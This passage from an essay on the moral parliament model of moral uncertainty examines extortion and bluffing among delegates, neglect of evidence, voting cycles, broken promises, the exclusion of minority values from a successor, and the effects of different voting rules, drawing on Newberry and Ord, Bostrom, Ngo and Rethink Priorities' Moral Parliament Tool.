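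|---|---|---|
| No deal | 10.9 | 81.9 |
| Full swap | 100 | 90 |
| Minority gives in to the threat | 0 | 91 |
| Majority carries out the threat | −889.1 | 81 |

The minority gives in. Compared with the full swap, the majority gains one point and the minority loses 100, but majority delegates who pursue only their own theory have no reason to mind the minority's loss. The minority's intense concern for one issue makes it easy to extort as well as easy to trade with.

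Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, raises the same problem for future groups with different moral views that trade with one another. In its example, Alice doesn't care about animals but threatens to mistreat many of them to extort resources from Bob, who does care about them. People with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carries out a threat. If some people do carry out threats, the damage could be enormous on views that give bad outcomes more weight than good ones. In a moral parliament, a majority that carried out its threat would make the person treat animals cruelly, although no theory the person finds plausible recommends it.

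Threats affect the bargaining models too, because they move the disagreement point. Take two theories that are dividing a budget, each of which values only its own share. With the worst case as the disagreement point, each gets a share equal to its credence. Now let one of them threaten, at no cost to itself, to make failure worse for the other by $T$ times what the whole budget is worth to that other theory. The victim's share becomes

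$$p_{\text{victim}} - p_{\text{threatener}}\,T$$

or zero if this is negative. A theory with 10 per cent credence can take the whole budget from one with 90 per cent if $T$ is 9. In the other direction, $T$ only has to be one ninth.

One way to stop this is to fix the credence-weighted lottery as the disagreement point, which one LessWrong participant thought was the only justified choice. Threats then have no effect, because everyone knows that a delegate who gets no deal will vote for its favourite. This rule is more useful than a general ban on blackmail because it provides a test of what is allowed. Delegates may offer to depart from their sincere votes but may not threaten to.

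The rule doesn't protect a party from sincere votes that happen to harm it. The utilitarian and anti-natalist donors in the earlier example undid each other's work without threatening anyone. A delegate could also falsely claim that the cruel option was its favourite, so the rule works only if someone knows what the delegates really want.

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, considers someone with 60 per cent credence that eating meat is permissible and 40 per cent that it is seriously wrong. The stronger side could insist on ordering the meat. Plant replies that the weaker side would then refuse to cooperate when the stronger side wanted something later, so the stronger side does better to "play nice". The threat of refusal protects a party with 40 per cent of the seats better than one with 10 per cent. In the ten-issue example, the majority would lose at most about nine points if the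 minority refused to trade.

Forethought doubts that a legal system that reliably prevented such threats among real groups would be stable and acceptable to everyone. A person imagining a parliament has an easier task, because they can ban threats without asking the delegates.

### Bluffing

Even without threats, the minority has a reason to hide how much it cares about issue 1. One vote on that issue is worth as much to it as 100 votes on any other. If the majority knows this and bargains hard, it can get all 90 of the minority's other votes for 0.9 of a vote on issue 1, which leaves the minority no better off. The minority can get more for its votes by understating how much it cares about issue 1.

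| Points the minority claims to have at stake in issue 1 | Fewest votes on issue 1 it can claim to need for its other 90 | Its votes on issue 1 after the trade |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (the truth) | 0.9 | 10.9 |
| 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 1 | 90 | 100 |

If the minority pretends to care equally about every issue, it gets the full swap even from the toughest negotiator, and the majority still gains. But the majority can also bluff by claiming to have 40 points at stake in issue 1. It would then offer at most a quarter of a vote on issue 1 for each vote elsewhere, while the minority claimed to need a whole vote. The talks would fail, and both sides would miss a deal worth 100 points to one and 90 to the other.

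A delegate can also feign interest in an issue to have something to trade. Suppose an eleventh issue is worth ten points to the majority, and the minority agrees with the majority on it. If the minority pretends to disagree, its ten votes on that issue are worth one point to the majority. The majority would trade all 90 of its votes on issue 1, worth 0.9 points, to get them. The minority then wins issue 1 without giving up anything it wanted.

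A participant on LessWrong expected all rational delegates to exaggerate their preferences. On a scale from 0 to 1, a delegate who rates a bill at 0.45 can get more in return for supporting it by claiming to rate it at 0. If everyone claims only 0 or 1, every trade is one vote for one vote, and the terms of trade no longer reflect how much the issues matter. Another participant replied that the decision-maker could decree that delegates reveal their true preferences, and saw no disadvantage in this.

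Newberry and Ord give the same reply to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. The theorem covers voting rules that pick a single winner from the voters' rankings without using chance. Under any such rule, if at least three options can win and no single voter always decides the outcome, some voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

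In the example of Kira's dinner, if No Pork's 20 delegates all vote for the curry, the pork pie wins with 40 votes against 30 each for the curry and the linguine. The 30 delegates for Vertebrate Welfare prefer the linguine, but they could defeat the pie by 60 to 40 if they voted for the curry, their second choice.

The theorem doesn't show that such opportunities are common or that using them does harm, and using this one would spare a pig. It doesn't apply to lotteries or to a majority vote between two options, where nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. Under the lottery that delegates believe will decide the vote, they have no reason to vote falsely unless they have made a deal. The theorem also covers only ballots, and delegates in the ten-issue example lie earlier, while negotiating a trade. Even a voting rule that nobody could manipulate wouldn't prevent those lies.

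It is reasonable to stipulate that the delegates are honest, because the person imagining them already knows how much each issue matters on each theory. The exception is a delegate whose views that person can't predict. For example, one LessWrong participant wanted to give some seats to intuition without knowing in advance how it would vote.

Even when delegates are honest, a hard bargainer can leave the minority with nothing extra, as in the first row of the table. An honest parliament therefore still needs a rule for dividing the gains, such as the Nash solution.

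### Neglect of evidence

People who are unsure which moral theory is true can investigate, and what they learn changes how many seats each theory has. On average, they shouldn't expect the evidence to raise their credence in any particular theory, because if they did, they should have raised it already. For example, a party with ten seats might have equal chances of ending up with 19 or with one. If it values every seat equally, it gains nothing on average from the inquiry and won't give up anything to support it.

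The problem is worse when the delegates have a good compromise to lose. In an example from Lloyd, someone is evenly split between two theories and can make a purchase that scores 900 on both. Each theory's favourite purchase scores 1,000 on that theory. Before buying, the person can pay an infallible oracle to reveal which theory is true. Under MEC, the person should pay up to 100 points, since they could then score 1,000 instead of 900. But a delegate who thinks the oracle is equally likely to endorse either theory would refuse to consult it even for free, unless the other theory's favourite purchase scored at least 800 on the delegate's theory.

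Lloyd answers that the delegates don't share the person's doubts. Each is certain of its own theory, so each expects the oracle to endorse it and will sacrifice up to 100 points, as MEC recommends. The delegates still accept whatever the oracle says, but each predicts a different answer.

Moral philosophy seldom provides an oracle, and the agreement with MEC doesn't extend to weaker evidence. Consider a person who is evenly split between two theories and divides a budget in proportion to their credences. Each theory values only its own share. A study will point to the true theory with probability $q$, so afterwards the person's credence in the theory it favours is $q$. Each delegate then expects an average share of

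$$q^2+(1-q)^2$$

of whatever money is left after paying for the study. MEC, if the two theories share a scale, would give all the remaining money to the theory that the study favours.

| Reliability of the study | Most the delegates would pay, as a share of the budget | Most MEC would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 4 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 26 per cent | 38 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |

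The delegates' lower figures make sense for someone who will split the money whatever the study finds, because a small change in credence then moves only a little of it. The parliament undervalues moral learning here compared with MEC because the delegates split the money, not because they are reluctant to learn.

The delegates could close the gap by betting on the result. If they agree to give the whole budget to whichever theory the study supports, each expects a share of $q$, and they will pay as much as MEC would. But the person might then have to give everything to a theory in which they have only 60 per cent credence.

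Lloyd's rules would cancel such a bet, because they judge each decision by the contracts that the delegates would have made if the person had always had their present evidence and credences. In one of Lloyd's examples, the delegates agree how to spend 100 units of a resource that the person has a 20 per cent chance of receiving. Their contract gives about 75 units to one theory's preferred purchase. But if the resource arrives, Lloyd holds that only 55 should go to that purchase, which is what the delegates would have agreed if they had known the resource was coming. Lloyd's reason is that people shouldn't be governed by the "dead hand" of their past evidence or credences. As with the lottery, though, the person has the delegates negotiate with a belief that may be false, in this case that their contracts for the future will hold.

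Plant suggests a different remedy, adding some undecided delegates who would benefit from learning more. These delegates would have to vote while still undecided, so they would need their own theory of moral uncertainty. Plant also reports Patrick Kaczmarek's suggestion that delegates would look for facts that might win the others over. That would produce some inquiry, but each side would investigate only what it expected to help its case.

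It may be too much to ask any theory to value all kinds of learning. Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, finds that the principle that learning empirical truths is valuable conflicts with the same principle for moral and other normative truths.

### Whether the parliament needs delegates

The general reply to these objections is that the delegates are imaginary, so one can stipulate that they behave well. Bostrom wrote that "we want to postulate away" some features of real parliaments. The stipulations so far are that delegates believe in a lottery that never takes place, make no threats, tell the truth, trust contracts that the person may later set aside, and expect the evidence to prove them right.

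The stipulations that delegates are honest and make no threats are easier to defend than the stipulation that they are confident about evidence. The person already knows the theories' scores, so requiring honesty sacrifices nothing, and banning threats keeps the person from doing things that no theory recommends. But the delegates' forecasts about evidence contradict one another and the person's own, and the main reason to accept them is that they make the parliament value inquiry.

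Delegates this well behaved may be unnecessary. A participant on LessWrong doubted that "creative unexpected stuff" from intelligent delegates would bring the decisions closer to the right answer, especially inside a superintelligent AI. They suggested making the delegates follow a fixed algorithm for accepting deals, or replacing the parliament with an algorithm inspired by one. Someone else proposed normalising each theory's scores and averaging them, weighted by credence.

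Newberry and Ord point out that MEC is already a kind of parliament. Its delegates don't strategise or make deals, and they use range voting, in which they score every option and the one with the highest total wins. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that such equivalences might mean their proposal "adds little of substance to the debate".

In the ten-issue example, the credence-weighted average does as well as the delegates. If each party's scores are rescaled so that winning all ten issues is worth 1, issue 1 is worth 100/109 to the minority and 1/91 to the majority. Weighted by credence, these values become 0.092 and 0.010, so the minority wins issue 1 and loses the rest, as in the full swap. The minority would keep winning issue 1 until the majority's stake in it reached about 10.2 points, compared with 10 for the full swap. Bostrom's prediction therefore holds in this example without any bargaining.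 But the limit depends on the rescaling method, and equalising the variance of the scores instead lowers it to about 3.4 points, as under quadratic voting.

The two methods also give different results in another example from the LessWrong discussion. A person will have to choose either between A and B or between C and D, with equal probability. Under the first theory, A is two points better than B, and C is one point better than D. Under the second, B is one point better than A, and D is two points better than C. If the person has less than one third credence in the second theory, the normalised average always favours A and C, so the second theory's preferred option is never chosen.

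Under the unweighted Nash solution, with the lottery as the disagreement point, the probability of D is 2.25 times the person's credence in the second theory, up to a maximum of 1. At 30 per cent credence, that theory has a 67.5 per cent chance of prevailing on the issue where its stakes are higher. A participant added that, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, one can always describe such a bargain afterwards as a weighted sum of the theories' scores. But the weights change with the credences and the agenda, so no fixed way of normalising the scores reproduces the bargains.

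Bargaining is therefore a real alternative to averaging, though a formula can calculate the bargain without imagined delegates. Averaging would not solve the parliament's problem with sequences of choices, because Gustafsson's objection also applies to normalised scores.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes a simulated agent in which moral theories act as delegates and learn to vote strategically, a method called Nash voting. In one test, a trolley was heading towards a large group of people. The agent could do nothing, as deontology preferred, push a large man onto the track, as utilitarianism preferred, or divert the trolley towards two people. The third option looked like an appealing compromise, but strategic voting failed to find it. In the classic trolley problem, the number of people in danger made no difference to the vote. The theories' votes began to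 reflect the stakes only when the agent faced two such problems in each run.

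## Voting cycles, broken promises and the exclusion of minorities

The parliament can be unstable even when the delegates are honest and make no threats. Its verdicts on separate choices can contradict one another, and its deals can fail between one vote and the next. A majority can also vote to exclude a minority from all future decisions.

### Cycles

Newberry and Ord see contradictory verdicts as a major theoretical problem for their proposal. In their example, a person has one-third credence in each of three theories that rank three options differently.

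| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Second |
| B | Second | Best | Worst |
| C | Worst | Second | Best |

A beats B because the delegates for theories 1 and 3 outvote those for theory 2. B beats C and C beats A by the same two-to-one margin. Voting theorists call this cycle the Condorcet paradox. My Favourite Option has the same fault.

A cycle can leave the person worse off on every theory. Suppose each theory's best option scores 2, its second 1 and its worst 0. The person starts with A, and each swap carries a fee that amounts to a loss of 0.1 on every theory. The person swaps A for C, then C for B, then B for A, with two thirds of the delegates approving each swap. The person ends up with A again and is 0.3 points worse off on all three theories.

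Vote trading can't prevent this if each choice comes up alone. In the LessWrong discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out that a decision between only A and B leaves "no scope for negotiation". The delegates have no third option to compromise on and no other vote to trade.

Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill had proved that similar procedures produce cycles if people apply them after learning which choice they face. Cotton-Barratt thought that much the same proof would cover the parliament, and therefore favoured having the delegates negotiate before they know which choice will come up.

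That would stop the person from paying the fees, because delegates who considered the three swaps together would not accept them all when refusing them all is better on every theory. But it might not remove the cycle. Suppose there are no fees and the person will face only one of the three pairs, each equally likely. If the majority decides each pair, each option wins in one case out of three, so every theory gets 1 point on average. The lottery is also worth 1 point to each theory. Since the three theories' scores for any option add up to 3, no agreement can raise one theory's average without lowering another's, so the delegates have no reason to replace the cycle with a consistent ranking.

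### The price of avoiding fanaticism

Newberry and Ord describe intransitive verdicts as "almost a necessary price" of avoiding fanaticism. They rely on a result about factual uncertainty from Nick Beckstead's 2013 dissertation. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate the result with a story. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent, and keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket has less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of working, and the person dies that night.

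Each swap seems to be an improvement, yet the last ticket seems far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of the value of such gambles has at least one of three unattractive properties:

- Recklessness: for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, however tiny, some finite prize is so large that a gamble on it at that probability is better than the certain benefit.
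- Timidity: sometimes no increase in the size of a prize, however large, can make up for a tiny reduction in its probability.
- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If a theory isn't timid, a series of gambles, each better than the one before, can lower the probability of the prize as far as one likes. If the theory is also transitive, the final gamble must be better than the certain benefit at the start, so the theory is reckless.

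A parliament of 100 delegates can face a similar series. Suppose option 0 is worth 1 point to every delegate. Option 1 is worth 10 points to 99 of them and nothing to the other, option 2 is worth 100 points to 98 of those 99 and nothing to the rest, and so on up to option 98. In a vote between two neighbouring options, the delegates who value the later one prefer it, one delegate prefers the earlier one, and those who consider both worthless abstain. The later option wins every vote, including the final one, which it wins by 2 to 1. The person therefore ends up with option 98, which 98 delegates consider worthless, even though option 0 would beat it by 98 to 2 in a direct vote.

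That direct vote protects the parliament against fanaticism, since two delegates can't override the other 98 however much the two have at stake. But it contradicts the parliament's other votes, which accepted every step from option 0 to option 98. If the delegates' points were on a shared scale, MEC would avoid the contradiction by recklessly choosing option 98 over option 0.

But the trilemma doesn't explain the cycle among A, B and C, because that example involves no enormous stakes or improbable theories. Averaging the three theories' scores would make the options equally good, which is neither fanatical nor contradictory. Intransitivity also isn't the only alternative to recklessness, as Newberry and Ord recognise when they suggest exploring timid approaches to moral uncertainty.

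Timidity has its own problems. In another example from Beckstead and Thomas, a mechanism has a 10 per cent chance of being activated and saving 1,000 lives. Someone could redesign it to save 10,000, with a 1 per cent risk of a fault that would reduce the number to 999. The redesign seems clearly better. After a thousand such changes, the mechanism has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory may have to deny that the final mechanism is better than the original, even though every change looked like a clear improvement.

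MEC's supporters face a related problem. Beckstead and Thomas assume that each theory ranks gambles by expected utility, that a morally uncertain person does too, and that the person prefers one option to another whenever some theory favours it and none opposes it. By Harsanyi's theorem, the person's utility function is then a weighted sum of the theories' functions, with every weight above zero. If one theory is reckless, its function has no upper limit, so the sum has none either, and the person must be reckless too. The argument needs no intertheoretic comparisons, and it applies however little credence the person has in the reckless theory. Anyone who rejects the parliament because of its cycles should weigh those cycles against this recklessness.

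### Promises and the order of votes

In the ten-issue example, where the minority gets issue 1 and the majority gets the other nine, the side that gets its issues first no longer needs the other's votes and can break its promise. Breaking it would gain either side 0.9 points on its own scale. But compared with no deal, the minority gains 89.1 points from the deal, while the majority gains only 8.1.

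This matters if the parties expect to trade again. Suppose that after each session of ten issues there is a fixed chance of another just like it, and that a party that breaks a promise never gets another deal. If cheating gains a party $c$ points and each future deal is worth $g$ points to it, it does best to keep its promise when the chance of another session is at least

$$\frac{c}{c+g}$$

| Order of votes | Party that could cheat | Chance of another session needed | The same, if the majority has 5 points at stake in issue 1 |
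|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 first | Minority | 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Issue 1 last | Majority | 10 per cent | 50 per cent |

The deal is closest to self-enforcing when the party that gains more from trading, here the minority, receives the other side's votes first and casts its own promised votes later. If everyone knows there won't be another session, the deal needs enforcement whichever side votes first.

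Winning issue 1 before giving the majority its votes on other issues helps the minority only if the majority can't later reverse that win. Newberry and Ord leave open when a moral parliament should repeal its earlier policies. If issue 1 is whether to make a donation, the majority can't undo the decision once the person has given the money. But if it is whether to stop eating meat, the majority can reopen the question as soon as it has the minority's votes on everything else.

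A participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that delegates would also bargain over the order of the votes, and suggested holding all the votes at once. That removes the advantage of going second, but delegates could still break their promises.

Combining the issues in one motion can prevent broken promises under open majority rule. In the earlier version with two rival parties of 45, one party could propose a package that gives issue 1 to the minority and the other nine issues to itself. The package passes with 55 votes and fails if either partner withdraws, so neither can take its part of the deal and refuse the rest. The party left out can still offer one of the partners a better deal before the vote.

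Politicians who trade votes can sign contracts or ruin the reputation of a colleague who cheats. Inside one mind, no one can enforce a deal between the parties. When issue 1 comes up last, the person has to do something they are 90 per cent sure is wrong because of a bargain they imagined earlier, and only their own resolve makes them do it. They could commit themselves in advance, for example by giving the money to a trustee, but this removes issue 1 from the agenda rather than making the promise binding.

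One LessWrong participant suggested that delegates trade changes in their preferences instead of promises. Suppose two delegates each care strongly about a different bill and slightly about the other's. Each could agree to reverse their slight preference, and both would then want to vote as they had agreed. But the participant thought such changes would probably affect the delegates' views on other issues too. The delegates could also change their preferences again in a later trade, so the arrangement wouldn't bind them either.

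### A successor that leaves some values out

A parliament can also decide who will make its future decisions. Participants in two MIRIx workshops in Boston, part of a series supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, described a problem they called "ensemble stability". One of them explained in the LessWrong discussion that an AI whose values form a voting body might design a more powerful successor and consider giving it only some of those values. The values that would be kept would vote for the plan, and the others would vote against it.

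Suppose three parties have 60, 30 and 10 delegates. They disagree about everything, and each party's influence equals its share of the seats. Each possible successor parliament comes up for a yes-or-no vote against one that represents all three parties. The parties included in a successor divide its seats in proportion to their present size.

| Parties in the successor | Share of the 60 | Share of the 30 | Share of the 10 | Votes in favour |
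|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
| The 60 and the 30 | 67% | 33% | 0 | 90 |
| The 60 and the 10 | 86% | 0 | 14% | 70 |
| The 30 and the 10 | 0 | 75% | 25% | 40 |
| The 60 alone | 100% | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Every successor that includes the largest party would win such a vote. If the party of 30 helps to exclude the party of 10, the largest party will then hold two thirds of the seats and could exclude the party of 30 in the same way. If the party of 30 foresees this, it should vote against the first exclusion, but the party of 60 can pass the last proposal in the table without any help.

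A parliament with no majority party isn't safe from exclusion either. With parties of 40, 35 and 25, any two can exclude the third. The smallest party would get 42 per cent of the seats in a successor parliament shared with the middle party, and 38 per cent in one shared with the largest. The middle party would also do better with the smallest than with the largest, so the two would exclude the largest party.

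The groups of 60, 30 and 10 delegates may not see the danger if they believe that a lottery will decide the vote. Suppose a single motion lists all the possible successors. Each delegate then does best by voting for a successor that represents only their own theory. The 10 expect a 10 per cent chance of total control, which they value as much as a permanent tenth of the seats. But the parliament secretly uses plurality rule, so the 60 win total control in one vote.

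Even a party that gives up very little by sharing power can be tempted to exclude the minority. In the ten-issue example, the majority would get just one point more from a successor without the minority than from the full swap.

Someone replied that building such a successor is almost the same as forming a permanent majority bloc. The two differ in how they interact with the lottery. A party of 60 wins an average of six out of ten separate draws, but in a single draw for control of the successor it wins all ten issues or none. The average is the same, so the change doesn't matter if the value of winning one issue doesn't depend on winning the others. If a party of 10 needs only one win, such as protecting one nature reserve, it has a 65 per cent chance in ten separate draws and a 10 per cent chance in a single draw. If the party of 60 has a project that fails unless it wins all ten issues,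 the single draw raises its chance from 0.6 per cent to 60 per cent.

### Rules against exclusion

The workshop participants looked for a voting system that could be relied on not to exclude anyone, but none they tried worked. Requiring unanimity for every new successor would protect the 10. But it would also let a single delegate block a successor that everyone else wanted and demand concessions for letting it through, a threat much like those the lottery makes possible.

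Their other idea was a special rule for votes about successors, but they thought it would be hard to define a successor without leaving loopholes. For example, the 60 and the 30 could form a majority bloc by agreeing to vote together forever, and the rule wouldn't apply because they hadn't built anything. They could also let the 10 have seats in the successor but move all the important decisions to another system that they control.

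The participant who made the comparison with a bloc suggested that the delegates could all promise to vote against proposals for exclusion before knowing which ones would come up, or in what order. The pretended lottery makes this pact more attractive to the largest party, because the 60 believe that the 30 and the 10 together would have a 40 per cent chance of shutting them out.

But the same participant doubted that everyone would sign. A party that expects to get most of what it wants by negotiating has good reason to sign the pact, but one that expects to act first may prefer to try excluding the others. Suppose the 60 expect to get 80 per cent of what they want if nobody is excluded, everything if they exclude the others and nothing if the others exclude them. They believe that each attempt at exclusion has a 60 per cent chance of success. If they get only one attempt before the others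 retaliate, they might well sign, but if they get two, their chance of success rises to 84 per cent and they should refuse. If the 60 knew the real voting rule, they would never sign, because they could be sure of winning on the first attempt.

A pact is also only a promise, made before the delegates know which proposals will come up. Once they know, the 60 can see that breaking it would give them everything. Hiding the parties' sizes during the talks might persuade all the delegates to sign, but the 60 would have the same reason to break the pact once they learned their size.

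### Loyalty within a coalition

In 2019, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked whether anyone had discussed moral parliaments thoroughly. He later looked for conditions under which the parts of a mind might keep their commitments to one another. His *Coalitional agency* (2024) treats an agent's goals as smaller agents that pursue their own interests. These smaller agents bargain with one another and with a further goal of making the whole set more systematic. Outside rewards and pressures affect the bargaining but don't dominate it.

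In this account, locking in influence can protect the weak. A simple goal may gain influence early and keep it after other goals have become far more sophisticated, just as a person's childhood goals can still affect how they live as an adult. The Boston participants worried instead that the strong would use their present power to lock the weak out.

Ngo recognises that nothing outside the agent enforces its internal agreements. Later versions of the agent could be under great pressure to break the commitments of earlier ones, especially if the earlier versions were badly mistaken and keeping their promises now requires large sacrifices. The earlier versions would usually be too limited to predict whether later ones would keep those promises.

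Ngo tentatively argues from symmetry. If I break my past self's commitments, what will stop my future self from breaking mine? An agent gains a lot from being able to trust itself over time, so many agents might come to keep such commitments. Ngo adds that an agent with greater abilities and resources can usually satisfy its past selves' wishes with little sacrifice.

The argument from symmetry gives the party of 30 a good reason not to exclude the 10, because it could be excluded next. The party of 60 has that reason only if it might one day be a minority, for instance because new arguments reduce the person's credence in its theory. But it could remove that risk by building a successor that represents it alone and never reconsiders. The possibility of losing support could therefore lead it to exclude the others while it still has a majority.

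A better reason for hope is that the majority sometimes loses little by keeping the minority. In the ten-issue example it loses only one point out of 91, and even a slight concern for keeping its word could outweigh that loss. But this concern would have to come from outside the majority's own moral theory, and the model gives delegates no other aims.

Ngo also points to the United States, which began as a coalition of states and has balanced their rights against the benefits of central power ever since. But a single mind lacks the courts, elections and written constitution that protect the states' bargain.

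Ngo calls the whole approach speculative and vague, and says a central aim of further research is to find out whether agents would converge on keeping such commitments. Ngo also lists a difficulty close to the Boston problem, which is that an agent's parts have little reason to trust that a top-down reorganisation will serve them. Ngo suggests that small local changes, each removing some inconsistency, might be easier to trust. If a parliament replaced itself piece by piece, the 10 could at least see how each change affected them before the next one, although they still wouldn't have the votes to stop it.

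## Choosing a voting rule, and parliaments that have been built

A moral parliament could use many voting rules besides plurality and the lottery, and the choice of rule can determine whether a small party gets everything it wants or nothing. Suppose 100 delegates, 45 for one theory, 35 for another and 20 for a third, must choose one of four options. Each theory's best option scores 100 and its worst scores 0.

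| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party of 45 | 100 | 0 | 45 | 40 |
| Party of 35 | 0 | 100 | 45 | 40 |
| Party of 20 | 0 | 50 | 60 | 100 |

If the delegates vote honestly and make no deals, four rules produce four different winners, and the lottery leaves the result to chance.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Winner | Value to the party of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (votes) | 45 | 35 | 0 | 20 | A | 0 |
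| Approval (approvals) | 45 | 55 | 20 | 20 | B | 50 |
| Borda count (points) | 135 | 125 | 200 | 140 | C | 60 |
| Range voting (average score) | 45 | 45 | 48 | 52 | D | 100 |
| Proportional chances | 45% | 35% | 0 | 20% | Drawn by lot | 37.5 on average |

In the approval vote, delegates approve every option that is at least half as good as their favourite. The Borda count gives an option one point for each option that a delegate ranks below it.

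The Borda count ranks C above D, while range voting ranks D above C. Each of the 80 delegates in the two larger parties prefers C by five points, and each of the other 20 prefers D by 40. The Borda count treats each of these preferences as one place in a ranking, so the 80 outweigh the 20. Range voting adds up the points, which come to 400 for C and 800 for D.

A wins under plurality voting, although it would lose a direct vote against any of the other three options by 55 to 45. The lottery looks better for the party of 20, but no agreement on this motion alone would make all three parties better off than the lottery. If plurality voting secretly decides the outcome, A wins and the party of 20 gets nothing.

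The winner under approval voting also depends on what delegates count as acceptable. If an option must be at least 80 per cent as good as their favourite, they elect A. At 50 per cent they elect B, and at 45 per cent they elect C.

### Rival theories as voting rules

Newberry and Ord recast the parliament's main rivals as parliaments with particular rules, although they don't prove exact equivalence. My Favourite Theory gives absolute power to the party with the most delegates, so it selects A. Applying it requires sorting the delegates into parties, which is the familiar problem of how to count theories.

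My Favourite Option corresponds to approval voting by delegates who approve every option their theory permits and are not allowed to vote strategically or make deals. If each theory permits only its best option, as Kira's utilitarian views do, A wins again.

If MEC is a form of range voting, each way of comparing theories is a restriction on the scores that delegates may give. One restriction requires every delegate to use the full range from 0 to 100, as in the example. Another requires them to score honestly on a scale that all the theories share. If each of the largest party's points were worth twice as much on that scale as anyone else's, A would beat D by 90 to 70.

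### Theories that only rank

Some moral theories rank options without measuring how much better one is than another, so they can't supply the scores that range voting needs. According to *Metanormative Methods*, a survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, MacAskill argued in 2016 that the best voting rule under moral uncertainty is a Borda count weighted by credence.

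The argument for the Borda count is that it uses the whole of each ranking. Plurality voting counts only first choices, so it can elect an option that would lose a direct vote against every other option. The Simpson–Kramer method compares options two at a time but scores each only by its worst defeat, while the Borda count includes all of an option's comparisons. In the example, the Borda count elects C, which no party ranks first but which would beat every other option in a direct vote.

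MacAskill set aside the worry about false ballots because theories are not agents and can't hide their rankings. A person who misreported a theory's ranking "would only be deceiving herself".

The Borda count is also sensitive to which options are on the list. Suppose someone adds copies of D that every theory considers slightly worse than D itself. Each copy gives D another point from all 100 delegates, but it gives C a point only from the 80 who rank C above D. C starts 60 points ahead and its lead shrinks by 20 points with each copy, so four copies make D the winner. Near-copies are easy to produce when a language model writes the options. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which applies voting rules to diverse moral views, specifies ten answers to each of its demonstration questions and deliberately gives some of them identical moral profiles.

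### Who chooses the rule

Newberry and Ord raise an objection to their own proposal. MEC borrows the standard approach to uncertainty about facts, but political theory has no comparable standard for designing a parliament. Real parliaments differ in almost every respect, and every voting rule has at least one serious theoretical defect. Specifying the moral parliament completely might therefore be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

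Which answers seem sensible depends on one's moral views, so choosing a voting rule by its results would assume an answer to the question that the parliament was meant to settle. Someone who already believes that D is right will think range voting works well in the example, while someone who favours A will think it gives a fringe view too much power. Rethink Priorities nonetheless list intuitively correct results among their tests of a method.

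The delegates can't avoid this problem by voting on the rule. Suppose they judge plurality, approval, Borda and range voting only by the option each would elect. A plurality vote among the four rules then selects plurality, an approval vote selects approval voting, and the other two rules also select themselves.

Newberry and Ord reply that a family of rules is still a useful framework. Describing rival methods in the same terms makes them easier to compare and lets philosophers use what political theorists know about voting. For instance, few people would want the largest party in a real parliament to have absolute power, which counts against My Favourite Theory. Newberry and Ord leave open whether the framework can accommodate every plausible method.

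This is a good defence of the parliament as a way of thinking about moral uncertainty, but someone who has to act still needs a rule. One way to narrow the choice without looking at results is to ask what information the theories provide. MacAskill and colleagues do this, using MEC by default and other methods when the theories provide too little information for it. This test rules out range voting for theories that only rank options. But plurality, approval and the Borda count can all work with such theories, and the party of 20 in the example gets anything from 0 to 60 points depending on which is used.

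### Learning agents and the Moral Parliament Tool

Researchers have built several systems that resemble a moral parliament. In each, the designers divided the values into separate parties and supplied the procedure for reaching a decision. These systems are therefore not tests of whether values inside a single trained model would trade with one another.

Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman described an early example, a simulated agent, in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. Each theory had a budget of votes to use for or against actions during a run, much as with storable votes. When the theories voted strategically, the agent only occasionally chose the compromise of diverting the trolley, and only if the theories had trained without knowing which opponent they faced. This suggests that strategic voting helped prevent compromise.

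Ecoffet and Lehman also tried variance voting, which calculates each theory's votes by rescaling its scores so that all theories have the same variance. This chose the compromise when the credences in the two theories were fairly similar. But in another test, the researchers added a "doomsday" action that would harm a large number of people, and in many cases the agent stopped diverting the trolley and did nothing instead, though it never took the new action. The doomsday action increased the spread of the utilitarian scores more than the deontological ones, so after rescaling, the utilitarian votes on the remaining actions counted for less. The rat experiments among Abdullah's grant applications had a similar effect on the Nash solution.

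These agents operated in small grid worlds with two or three actions. The Moral Parliament Tool, which Rethink Priorities built in 2024, is closer to a practical aid. It lets users decide how to divide money among 19 hypothetical charitable projects. Users choose worldviews and give each one delegates in proportion to their credence in it. The worldviews differ on questions such as how much animals and future people count and how much risk is acceptable. The tool scores every project on every worldview, then applies the decision method the user selects.

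To see how much the method matters, Rethink Priorities modelled the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. The parliament was loosely based on a 2019 survey, and about two thirds of its delegates represented forms of utilitarianism. The delegates considered nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes.

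| Method | Recommended allocation |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Mainly the prevention of global catastrophes |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and work on AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | A broad mix, with surprisingly little for standard global health projects |
| Each worldview spends its own share | A very wide spread |
| Nash bargaining | Nearly the same wide spread |

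Ranked-choice voting repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers its votes until one option has a majority. In the tool, delegates under this rule vote on single projects, so one project always gets all the money. The other differences between the methods come from how each combines the same scores.

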